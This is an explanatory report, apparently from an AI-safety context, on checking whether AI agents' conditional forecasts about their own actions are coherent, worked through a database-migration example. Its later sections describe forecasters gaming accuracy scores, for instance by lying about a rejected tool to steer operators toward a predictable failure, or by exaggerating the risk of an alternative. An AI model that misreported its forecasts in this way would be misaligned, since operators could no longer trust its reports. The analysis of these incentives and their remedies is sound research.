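# Checking the coherence of AI agents' conditional forecasts about the outcomes of their own actions

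## What does it mean for an agent's forecasts to be coherent?

An AI agent is a system, today usually a language model connected to tools, that chooses actions and carries them out over several steps. People use agents to edit code, run commands on servers and fill in web forms. Before an agent acts, its operator can ask it how likely an outcome is if it takes one action, and how likely if it takes another. Each answer is an *own-action forecast*, the agent's probability for an outcome if it takes a given action. The operator can use these forecasts to compare the risks of two plans, and the agent can use them to choose between them.

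Checking the numbers is harder, because nobody can score a forecast before the outcome is known, and the outcome of an action the agent didn't take is never known. But forecasts on related questions constrain one another, and an operator can check immediately whether they satisfy those constraints. A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among all the ways things could go. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if at least one distribution matches every number in it. If no distribution does, the set is incoherent, and at least one of its numbers is wrong whatever happens next.

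### Five forecasts about a database

Take an invented case. An agent looks after a company's database and may migrate it to a new server tonight. Call that A. An outage may follow before morning. Call that O. The operator asks five questions and gets five answers:

- P(A) = 0.7, the probability that the agent will migrate the database. This is its *act probability*.
- P(O | A) = 0.2, the probability of an outage if it migrates.
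- P(O | not A) = 0.05, the probability of an outage if it doesn't.
- P(O and A) = 0.25, the probability that it migrates and an outage follows.
- P(O) = 0.30, the probability of an outage, with nothing supposed about the migration.

No single number here looks silly. The laws of probability apply to the numbers taken together.

The simplest law is that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. An agent that gives migrating a probability of 0.7 is committed to 0.3 for not migrating. The operator never asked for that second number, so checking this law can't reveal an inconsistency here, but forecasters do break it and closely related laws. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an AI forecaster that gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election.

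A coherent agent also never gives two things together a higher probability than either one alone. This follows from a wider norm that an agent should be no more confident in a claim than in anything it entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) illustrates the norm with George Eliot's novels. Anyone who is more confident that Eliot wrote more than six than that she wrote more than five has made a mistake, because writing more than six means writing more than five. The database agent meets this requirement, since its 0.25 for "O and A" is below its separate forecasts of 0.7 and 0.30.

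The agent's forecasts violate the product rule, P(O and A) = P(A) × P(O | A), where A is the migration and O is an outage. Over a hundred nights like this one, the agent would expect to migrate on 70, with an outage following on a fifth of those, or 14 nights. The probability of a migration with an outage should therefore be 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, but the agent gave 0.25.

The agent's forecasts also violate the *law of total probability*, which says that the probability of an outcome equals its probability in each case, weighted by the probability of that case and added up. In 100 nights, the 70 with a migration would have 14 outages, and the 30 without one would have 1.5 (5% of 30). The overall probability of an outage should therefore be 0.155, but the agent said 0.30.

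Changing the agent's 0.7 probability of migrating would not make its forecasts coherent. P(O) must be a weighted average of P(O | A) and P(O | not A), so it has to lie between 0.05 and 0.2, but the agent gave 0.30. Its 0.25 for P(O and A) would require an act probability of 1.25, since P(O | A) is 0.2.

It's also easy to miss the fault entirely. The three forecasts without an "if" in them (0.7, 0.25 and 0.30) fit together perfectly well, and so do the act probability and the two conditional forecasts (0.7, 0.2 and 0.05). They just fit different distributions:

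| Forecasts used | Migration and outage | Migration, no outage | Outage, no migration | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an "if" | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Act probability and conditionals | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.015 | 0.285 |

An operator who asked for only one of these sets would have found nothing wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that their measure of incoherence depends on the questions asked, and that adding questions can raise it but never lower it. Forecasts that show no incoherence on one set of questions may therefore still be incoherent on a larger set.

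### The sure loss

The classic argument that a forecaster should follow these laws is based on betting. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently in the 1920s and 1930s. In this argument, each stated probability is a price. A ticket on O pays 1 if the outage happens and nothing otherwise. An agent that gives O a probability of 0.30 should regard 0.30 as a fair price for the ticket, whether buying or selling. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at the forecaster's own prices that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, remarked almost in passing that a cunning bettor could make such a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability.

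De Finetti's theorem makes the link exact: a finite set of forecasts is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Both halves matter. If coherent forecasters could also face a sure loss, the threat of one would be no reason to be coherent. (Andrews and Sarkar credit the whole equivalence to de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the second half, that coherence protects against a Dutch book, to separate proofs by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955.)

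Conditional forecasts need tickets for called-off bets. A called-off bet on O given A works like an ordinary bet on O if A happens; otherwise the bet is void and the seller refunds the price. De Finetti had the idea by 1928, according to *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021), which translates the manuscripts. Someone who bets that a coin will land heads when thrown can't claim to have won if they don't throw it. The fair price of a called-off ticket is the conditional probability, so the database agent's price for O given A is 0.20.

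Ramsey defined conditional belief in the same way and added a warning. The odds a person accepts now on a bet that is void unless A happens may differ from the odds they would accept after becoming certain of A, because the news might unsettle their other beliefs. So P(O | A) is no prediction of what the agent would say once it had migrated the database. (Whether "if it migrates" should mean learning of a migration or imposing one is a separate problem, which belongs to the next section.)

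Now the book. At its own prices, the agent makes three trades:

| Trade | Migration and outage | Migration, no outage | No migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on "O and A" for 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sells a called-off ticket on O given A for 0.20 | −0.80 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Sells 0.2 of a ticket on A for 0.14 | −0.06 | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| **Total** | **−0.11** | **−0.11** | **−0.11** |

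Using 0.2 of a ticket makes the second and third rows together equivalent to selling one ticket on "O and A" for 0.14. In total, the agent loses 0.86 on those two rows if there is a migration and an outage, and gains 0.14 otherwise. So the agent has bought a ticket for 0.25 and sold the same ticket, in two pieces, for 0.14, which leaves it 0.11 worse off whatever happens.

De Finetti argued in the other direction, deriving the product rule from the requirement to avoid a sure loss, as Baratgin recounts. Textbooks usually adopt the rule as a definition. De Finetti wrote the gains on three such tickets, in the three possible cases, as three linear equations in the stakes. Unless the determinant is zero, a bettor can choose stakes that produce any gains they like, including a profit in all three cases. The determinant is zero exactly when the product rule holds. For the database agent it is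 0.25 − 0.14, which is the 0.11 again.

A second book exploits the 0.30 without using a ticket on the migration. The agent buys a ticket on O for 0.30, sells a called-off ticket on O given A for 0.20, and sells another on O given not A for 0.05. One of the two sold tickets is always void. The other pays out exactly when the bought ticket does, so the payouts cancel and only the prices affect the result. The agent loses 0.10 if it migrates and 0.25 if it doesn't. This sure loss doesn't depend on the 0.7, so it remains even if an agent's probability for its own choice is considered meaningless.

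### What if the agent won't bet?

An incoherent forecaster loses money only if someone places the bets and settles them. Nobody is going to offer such bets to a database agent, and it could decline them anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books treats this as a serious objection and adds others. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that the same faulty prices also allow a "Czech book", a set of opposite bets on which the forecaster is sure to win. Bets that are acceptable singly may also be unacceptable together. A person with four dollars who needs two for the bus might take either of two 2-dollar gambles and sensibly refuse to take both.

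I think these objections work against anyone who claims that incoherence is bad because it costs money. They are much weaker against a second reading, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms finds in Ramsey. On that reading, the bookmaker only dramatizes the defect, which is that the forecaster has valued the same thing in two ways. The database agent priced one ticket at 0.25 under one description and at 0.14 under another, and that conflict exists whether or not anybody trades on it. Ramsey complained that such a person's choice would depend on the precise form in which someone offered the options, "which would be absurd".

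Ramsey also replied more bluntly that all our lives we are in a sense betting, and that whenever we go to the station we bet that a train will run. Similarly, an agent that goes ahead with the migration because it puts the risk of an outage at 0.2 is betting the company's database on that number. If it had calculated the risk from 0.25 and 0.7 instead, it would have got about 0.36 and might have postponed the migration until the weekend.

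The argument assumes that a forecaster's probabilities affect how it values its options. The encyclopedia entry concludes only that, given idealised assumptions of this kind, incoherence is a defect in evaluation. It may not be irrational all things considered. A person who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and is less than fully confident in it, is technically incoherent but sensible. This excuse works less well for simple arithmetic like 0.7 × 0.2 than for hard logical truths.

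### An argument without bets

Another defence of coherence considers only how close forecasts come to the truth, not money. It uses the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Squaring the gap rewards honesty, as *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates with a forecaster whose real probability for an event is 0.6. The forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. If the gap were not squared, the expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.47, and the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if it rewards honesty as the Brier score does.

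Every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a better Brier score whatever happens, and no coherent set has such an alternative. De Finetti proved this, and Predd and colleagues proved the same for every continuous proper scoring rule that adds up penalties event by event. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, reports an extension to rules that don't simply add, and shows how far the continuity condition can be weakened. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, prove that the betting and accuracy tests agree for a standard family of proper rules, so forecasts are safe from a sure loss exactly when no rival forecasts are sure to outscore them.

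For any incoherent list of forecasts, there is a coherent list with a lower total Brier penalty however the world turns out. A list of forecasts can be represented as a point in space, with one coordinate for each event. Each way the world could turn out is also a point, made up of ones and zeros. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these outcome points, and they form a convex shape with the outcomes at its corners. An incoherent forecast lies outside the shape, and its total Brier penalty is its squared distance from whichever corner comes true. Because the shape is convex, moving the forecast to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every corner.

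Predd and colleagues state the theorem for plain events, and the database agent's three plain forecasts are coherent, so its fault shows up only when a conditional forecast joins the list. The natural way to score one is to copy the called-off bet and count its penalty only if the condition holds. Take P(A), P(O | A) and P(O and A), and compare the agent's answers with a coherent rival (0.71 × 0.265 is 0.188 after rounding):

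| Forecasts | Migration and outage | Migration, no outage | No migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's: 0.70, 0.20, 0.25 | 1.2925 | 0.1925 | 0.5525 |
| Coherent rival: 0.71, 0.265, 0.188 | 1.2834 | 0.1897 | 0.5395 |

These are total squared gaps, and the rival set has a slightly smaller one in every column. The guarantee applies only to the total, so an individual forecast can get worse. For example, the probability of an outage after migration is 0.265 in the rival set instead of 0.2. If 0.2 was right and the agent's mistake was the 0.25, then the repair has made the set more accurate as a whole but made the forecast that the agent needs for its decision less accurate.

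### Coherent, accurate, calibrated

People often confuse accuracy, calibration and coherence, but an agent's forecasts can have one without the others. Forecasts are *accurate* if they are close to what happens, or to the true probabilities if those are known. They are *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. *Coherence* depends only on how the forecasts fit with each other.

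Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. Its forecasts are absurd, but no bookmaker could make a Dutch book against them. The database agent would also be coherent if it kept its 0.7 for the migration and answered 0 to every question about an outage. Then 0.7 × 0 = 0, the weighted average is 0, and every law holds. If migrations in fact bring the database down one time in five, these coherent forecasts are dangerously wrong, whereas the original agent's incoherent forecasts at least included a 0.2.

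Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose half of all nights are quiet, with a 10% chance of an outage, and half are busy, with a 30% chance. An agent that gives an outage a probability of 0.2 every night is calibrated, since outages occur on 20% of nights. When asked for the chance of *no* outage, the same agent answers 0.9 on quiet nights and 0.7 on busy ones, which is also calibrated. But on a quiet night its probabilities for an outage and no outage are 0.2 and 0.9, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1. Calibrated forecasts can also differ in accuracy. Always answering 0.2 for an outage gives an average Brier score of 0.16, while answering 0.1 on quiet nights and 0.3 on busy ones would give 0.15 (lower is better).

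Coherence can be checked without outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar stress that calibration and the Brier score need outcomes, and they caution that any language model's coherence is a property of its responses, which may or may not reflect anything that deserves to be called belief. Not needing outcomes is even more useful than usual when an agent forecasts the results of its own actions. If the agent migrates the database tonight, nobody will ever find out how the same night would have gone without the migration, so no record of outcomes can settle whether 0.05 was right for that night. But the operator could have known before the agent acted that 0.05, 0.2 and 0.30 can't all be right.

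## What is different about forecasting one's own actions?

A weather forecaster can't affect whether it rains, but the database agent both forecasts outages and decides whether to run the migration that may cause one. This changes what its forecasts mean. "If it migrates" can express two different suppositions, under which an outage can have different probabilities. Some philosophers also deny that an agent can rationally assign a probability to its own choice while deliberating. Finally, forecasts for rejected actions can't be checked against outcomes, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can sometimes gain by lying.

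### Learning of a migration and ordering one

Suppose, with new numbers, that half of all nights are quiet and half are busy. The agent can see which kind of night it is and prefers to migrate the database on quiet ones, so it does so on 90% of quiet nights and 10% of busy ones. After a migration, the probability of an outage is 0.1 on a quiet night and 0.5 on a busy one. Without a migration, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.3.

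Suppose an engineer opens the log the next morning, sees that the agent migrated, and wants to know how likely it is that an outage followed. On average, over 100 nights, the agent migrates on 45 quiet nights, with 4.5 outages, and on 5 busy nights, with 2.5 outages. That makes 7 outages in 50 migrations, so the probability of an outage given that the agent migrated, P(O | A), is 0.14.

Now suppose the company's managers order a migration for a date they picked a month ago, whether or not that night is busy. The night is equally likely to be busy or quiet, so the probability of an outage is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. This is the *interventional probability*, the probability of an outcome if somebody imposes the action, written P(O | do(A)).

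Both numbers are correct. The 0.14 is lower because nine out of ten of the agent's migrations happen on quiet nights, so learning that a migration happened is evidence that the night was quiet. Ordering a migration doesn't make the night quieter. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, make the same distinction between studies that only record data and experiments that control it. They give the example of ice cream sales and crime, where we know by common sense that intervening on sales is unlikely to affect crime.

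Confusing the two can reverse a decision. Migrating raises the risk of an outage on both kinds of night. If somebody imposes the choice, the risk is 30% with a migration and 17.5% without. But most nights without a migration are busy, so P(O | not A) = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.275. In the log, outages therefore follow 27.5% of nights without a migration and 14% of nights with one, which makes migrating look like a way to prevent outages.

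### The back-door formula

The interventional probability can be worked out from the agent's ordinary record. Write z for the kind of night. By the product rule, the probability of a particular night, action and result is

P(z) × P(action | z) × P(result | action, z).

The three factors describe how common each kind of night is, how the agent chooses, and how outages arise. An order to migrate changes only the middle factor, which becomes 1 for migrating and 0 for not migrating. Adding up over the kinds of night gives the *back-door formula*:

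P(O | do(A)) = Σ P(O | A, z) × P(z).

Learning that the agent migrated leaves the middle factor in place. Dividing by P(A) then gives

P(O | A) = Σ P(O | A, z) × P(z | A).

The two formulas differ only in their weights. One uses the share of quiet nights among all nights (0.5), and the other uses their share among nights with a migration (0.9).

*A proof for the back-door criterion* (2024) derives the formula by letting z stand for all the direct causes of the action. The more general theorem in Javidian and Valtorta's *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria* allows z to be any set of variables that the action does not affect and that together block every "back-door" path, meaning a path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the action. The formula also requires that the agent sometimes migrates on each kind of night. If it never migrated on busy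 nights, the record would contain no data for estimating P(O | A, busy).

The gap closes once a forecast takes into account everything that influenced the choice. If the agent already knows that tonight is quiet, each sum reduces to the quiet-night term, with a weight of 1, and both formulas give 0.1. Learning that the agent chose to migrate adds nothing, because the choice was evidence only about what kind of night it is, which the agent already knows.

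The gap is small or absent when an agent forecasts from the same logs it will use to decide. It is larger when the forecaster knows less than the agent that chooses, for example because the forecaster is a fresh session with no access to tonight's traffic. A gap can also appear if something influences the agent's choice without the agent noticing. For example, the person who wrote its instructions might have nudged it towards waiting because they knew a busy week was coming.

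### Which forecast should guide the choice?

Philosophers disagree about which of these probabilities an agent should use. Evidential decision theorists weight outcomes by P(O | A), so they judge an action by how good they would expect the world to be if they learned that the agent had taken it. Causal decision theorists use something like P(O | do(A)), because they count only what the action would cause.

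The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take one closed box or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. An evidential theorist calculates an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. A causal theorist replies that the money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both always yields $1,000 more. Both theorists have coherent forecasts, but they disagree about which forecast to use to calculate expected value.

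The database agent's case is usually less contentious. An evidential theorist wouldn't treat a good log as a reason to migrate on a busy night, since the agent can see that the night is busy and should condition its forecast on that. Newcomb's problem is harder because the predictor may have detected something about the agent that the agent can't detect in itself. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that such problems matter for AI agents in particular, since an agent's surroundings may include copies of it, or others who can read its source code.

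An AI agent can also end up with evidential forecasts without anyone intending it. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In the standard version, its actions come from outside the world it models, like a player's button presses in a video game. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant that models its own actions and observations as one sequence. When this variant supposes that it takes an action, it gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the action, so it treats the action as evidence about the world and follows a kind of evidential decision theory.

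Wyeth and Hutter also prove that the variant can fail in a trivial environment, where each reward copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the variant assigns to the correct sequence of rewards falls towards zero. In the proof, an adversary picks those actions, and it is an open question whether the agent would ever choose them itself.

Language models may have a similar tendency, since they learn partly from records of what people and programs chose to do and what happened next, and such records mostly show P(O | A). Experiments on how well models answer interventional questions come later in the report, but an operator can at least word the question unambiguously. "If we learn tomorrow that you migrated" conditions on the action, while "if we make you migrate tonight, whatever you think of it" specifies an intervention.

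### Can an agent have a probability for its own choice?

The checks on the database agent in the previous section used its act probability of 0.7. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that nearly anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's own control. Isaac Levi summed up this view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, an agent may have a probability for its choice before it starts deliberating, and onlookers may have one throughout, but the agent can't rationally have one while deliberating.

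Spohn's first argument is about bets. Suppose the agent values migrating tonight at 10 and waiting at 8, and a bookmaker sells tickets that pay out if it waits:

- A ticket that pays 5 and costs 1. The agent buys it and waits, ending up with 8 + 5 − 1 = 12.
- A ticket that pays 5 and costs 4. Waiting would now yield only 9, so the agent declines and migrates.
- A ticket that pays 50 and costs 46. The agent buys it and waits, ending up with 12 again.

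The agent refuses to pay 80% of the prize but pays 92% of a larger one, because its decision depends only on whether the prize exceeds the price by more than 2. The prices it accepts therefore reflect its preferences, not how likely it thought it was to wait. If a probability is a fair betting price, the agent has no probability for its own choice.

Hájek answers in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that probabilities aren't betting prices. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake. The bet changes how likely he is to fall asleep, so it can't measure how confident he was without it. This seems right, but it undermines one of the two Dutch books in the previous section. That book included a ticket on the migration, which the agent controls, so only the other book is a good argument for coherence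 here.

Spohn also argued that act probabilities are useless, because an agent picks the action it likes best, however probable that action is. James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, partly agrees. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes him as saying that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A". But he thinks agents can avoid this fallacy without giving up act probabilities, by keeping an action's probability out of the calculation of its expected utility. Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both the betting argument and the uselessness argument in *Does Practical deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, and Levi replied to him in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

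Levi's own argument starts from an agent who is certain that she will choose rationally. She therefore gives a probability of 0 to every option that isn't among the best. Levi says that an option isn't a real possibility for her if she is certain she won't take it. That leaves only the best options, so principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Hájek objects that rational people needn't be certain of their own rationality, and that even if they are, they may need time to work out which option is best. He also objects that someone who is certain she will order red wine is still able to order white.

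Hájek also points out that the ban would rule out probabilities for events other than one's own acts. If he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he takes a holiday in Iraq, then any probability he gives to her worrying is also his probability of going. Similarly, if the database agent gives P(O | A) = 0.2 and P(O | not A) = 0.05, an overall outage probability of 0.155 implies an act probability of 0.7. Forbidding the agent to say how likely it is to migrate therefore means also forbidding it to give the overall probability of an outage, which is the number its operator most wants.

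Some of this dispute is about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the ban holds if a probability is simply a disposition to bet, but that a trivial extension of that model removes it. The ban matters even less for AI agents, because an operator can run the same agent on many similar nights and count the migrations, or ask a separate session for a forecast. Both methods give an onlooker's probabilities, which nobody in the debate objects to.

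Timing matters because an agent's probabilities for its own acts can change as it deliberates. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which an agent starts out undecided, calculates the expected utility of each option, raises the probability of options with higher expected utility than its current mixture, and repeats until one option has a probability of nearly 1. An agent can thus give an act a probability of 0.7 halfway through and 0.99 a minute later without being inconsistent. An operator who asks for P(A) early and P(O) late may get two probabilities that are incoherent together but that the agent never held at the same time.

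### When the agent is sure what it will do

The closer an agent gets to a decision, the less the law of total probability says about the options it is rejecting. If P(A) = 1, the law becomes

P(O) = 1 × P(O | A) + 0 × P(O | not A).

When P(A) = 1, the agent can give any probability for an outage if it doesn't migrate, and the equation still holds. The check is only slightly more sensitive at P(A) = 0.99. If the agent gives 0.9 for the risk of waiting when it should have given 0.05, its overall probability of an outage changes by only 0.0085, less than one percentage point. An agent could therefore justify its decision by greatly exaggerating the danger of the alternative, with barely any effect on the result of this check.

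When an agent is certain it will do A, P(not A) is 0, so P(O | not A), which is P(O and not A) divided by P(not A), becomes 0/0 and is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly this can affect an agent's decisions. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so it should take the $10.

The agent is a short program that can reason about its own source code and its surroundings, which pay out whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One statement of this form, S, is "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0."

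1. Suppose that a proof of S exists. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this fact about itself.
5. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. So a proof of S does exist.

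The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Its beliefs contain no contradiction. It is wrong about the $10 bill, but it never takes that bill, so it never finds out, and thinking longer doesn't correct the mistake.

Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses a reasoner whose probabilities are market prices set by competing traders. A trader with enough money can make an action look so bad that the agent never takes it. The trader's bets on that action are then always called off, in the sense described in the previous section, so its pessimism is never tested. It loses no money and can do the same in the next round.

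Adding some uncertainty about the choice removes the 0/0 but doesn't make the forecasts sensible. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant use, an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because it would have to be malfunctioning to do so. This is an extreme case of the gap between learning that the agent goes right and ordering it to go right. The agent's P(O | A) may be accurate for cases where a cosmic ray has damaged it, but it is useless for deciding which path to take.

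A better remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, at moments it can't predict, so that it has real experience of every option. But this experience can still mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can judge character perfectly. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, but a settled policy of stealing would cost the applicant the job. An agent that used its random thefts to forecast the outcome of deliberate theft would therefore be wrong.

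### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the event it is about. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast is high. In their example, a published forecast p leads to a bank run with probability

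f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI announces 0.3, the probability becomes about 0.25, so the forecast was too high. If it announces 0.7, the probability becomes about 0.72, so the forecast was slightly too low. Only 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are exactly right once published. Each of these forecasts is coherent and would be calibrated, yet the bank is nine times as likely to fail after one of them as after another. The operator can't determine which is preferable by checking the forecasts.

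With this formula, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy gets the best expected Brier score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which isn't even one of those three. The run then has a probability of 0.946, and the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the best-scoring forecast differs from the only honest one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

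An agent's statements about itself can also make themselves true. An agent that has just written that it will probably migrate may go on to migrate because it wrote that. Demski and Garrabrant note that if an agent does what a predictor says it will do, the predictor controls the agent by choosing which prediction to share.

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action solves part of the problem. If the newspaper's forecast affects the bank only through how the bank's managers respond, it can't change what happens after a given response. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) makes this point, but adds that the forecaster can still influence which action somebody takes.

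### Why accuracy payments can reward lying

Suppose an operator has two tools for migrating the database. The old tool works with probability 0.6 and the new one with probability 0.05. The operator doesn't know these probabilities, so they ask a forecaster for both, use the tool with the higher forecast, and evaluate the forecast for that tool with the Brier score.

The expected penalty for an honest forecast p is p × (1 − p). If the forecaster is honest, the operator uses the old tool, and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster says 0.04 for the old tool and is honest about the new one, the operator uses the new tool, and the expected penalty falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The lie about the old tool is not penalized, because nobody finds out how that tool would have done. The forecaster gets a lower expected penalty by steering the operator to a tool that will almost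 certainly fail, because its outcome is easier to predict.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm discovered this problem in 2010. According to Hudson, they proved that no scoring rule can remove it if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. An agent that forecasts its own actions wouldn't need to lie. If its training rewarded accurate forecasts about the actions it took, it could earn the reward by taking predictable actions.

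Paying several forecasters for improving on each other's predictions gives them another reason to misreport. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The latest forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

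*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proposes a two-part fix. The decision-maker chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the chosen action. If an action with a 10% chance is chosen, the score for its forecast is multiplied by ten, so on average each forecast counts equally, whatever the actions' probabilities.

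In the example with the tools, suppose the operator uses the tool with the higher forecast 90% of the time. The expected penalties are now:

| Forecasts for the old and new tool | Chance of using the old tool | Expected penalty for the old tool | Expected penalty for the new tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.60, 0.05 | 90% | 0.24 | 0.0475 | 0.2875 |
| Lying: 0.04, 0.05 | 10% | 0.5536 | 0.0475 | 0.6011 |

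The lie still changes which tool the operator will probably use, but this no longer helps the forecaster. The false 0.04 now counts in full, and lying more than doubles the total penalty.

Chen and colleagues also prove that randomising is necessary. If an action has no chance of happening, two forecasters who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest answer. Picking the action by a lottery with known odds also stops the agent's preference for quiet nights from distorting the record, and the reweighted results estimate P(O | do(A)).

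The operator must sometimes choose the action that looks worse, so under the 90% rule the chance of a successful migration falls from 0.6 to 0.545. The operator could use the worse tool only once in a thousand times, but would then have to multiply that tool's score by a thousand, and the possible payments grow without limit as the chance of using that tool shrinks. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who promises to hire the slower developer now and then is "simply not credible". The promise is even less believable if one of the actions is deleting the only backup. Hudson adds that when the payments serve as a training signal, tiny probabilities require enormous amounts of data.

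Two other repairs avoid the lottery. In one, Hudson has two or more forecasters compete, and scores each by how far it beats the average of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the operator towards a predictable action, because its rivals' forecasts become more accurate too. The operator can always take the best action, but the basic version does not reward honest forecasts about the actions that the operator rejects. The main proofs also assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for two copies of a language model that may share the same mistakes.

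In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action that the decision-maker always follows. Their solution is in effect to sell the expert shares in the project, so the expert profits from a good recommendation. But such a scheme can give the expert a strict reason to be honest only about the expected value of the recommended action. Any reward for getting other details right would again make predictable actions more attractive.

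An ordinary agent has no lottery or rival, so coherence is one of the few available checks on its forecasts for rejected actions. The check is limited because false forecasts can still be coherent. The forecaster's 0.04 and 0.05 were perfectly coherent, even though the 0.04 was false. Lying coherently is harder when the operator also asks about the old tool's separate points of failure, because all the answers have to be consistent with the false 0.04.

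### Which laws still apply?

An operator who applies the law of total probability to interventional forecasts, which are about imposed actions, can mistake a coherent agent for an incoherent one. The agent that prefers quiet nights is fully coherent, with P(A) = 0.5 and P(O) = 0.2075. Its forecasts on learning of each action satisfy the law: 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.2075. But the same calculation with its interventional forecasts gives 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.2375, and the operator would wrongly blame the agent for the gap of 0.03.

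Interventional forecasts must still fall within looser limits, provided that a migration works the same way whether the agent chose it or somebody ordered it. An order makes no difference on nights when the agent would have migrated anyway, so P(O | do(A)) is at least P(O and A). The other nights can add at most P(not A), so the upper limit is P(O and A) + P(not A). For this agent the limits are 0.07 and 0.57, and its forecast of 0.30 is well inside them.

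The agent from the previous section breaks even these limits. It gave a probability of 0.25 to migrating and having an outage, but only 0.2 to an outage if it migrates. Its overall outage forecast of 0.30 is also too high, because if its conditional forecasts of 0.2 and 0.05 were about imposed actions, P(O) could only be between 0 and 0.25. So its forecasts are incoherent whichever way it understood "if".

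| Law | Forecasts on learning that the agent took the action | Forecasts if somebody imposes the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Within one action** | | |
| An outcome and its negation add up to 1 | Binds | Binds |
| A broader outcome is at least as probable as a narrower one | Binds | Binds |
| The forecast is a weighted average over quiet and busy nights | Binds, with weights from the nights when the agent takes this action | Binds, with weights from all nights |
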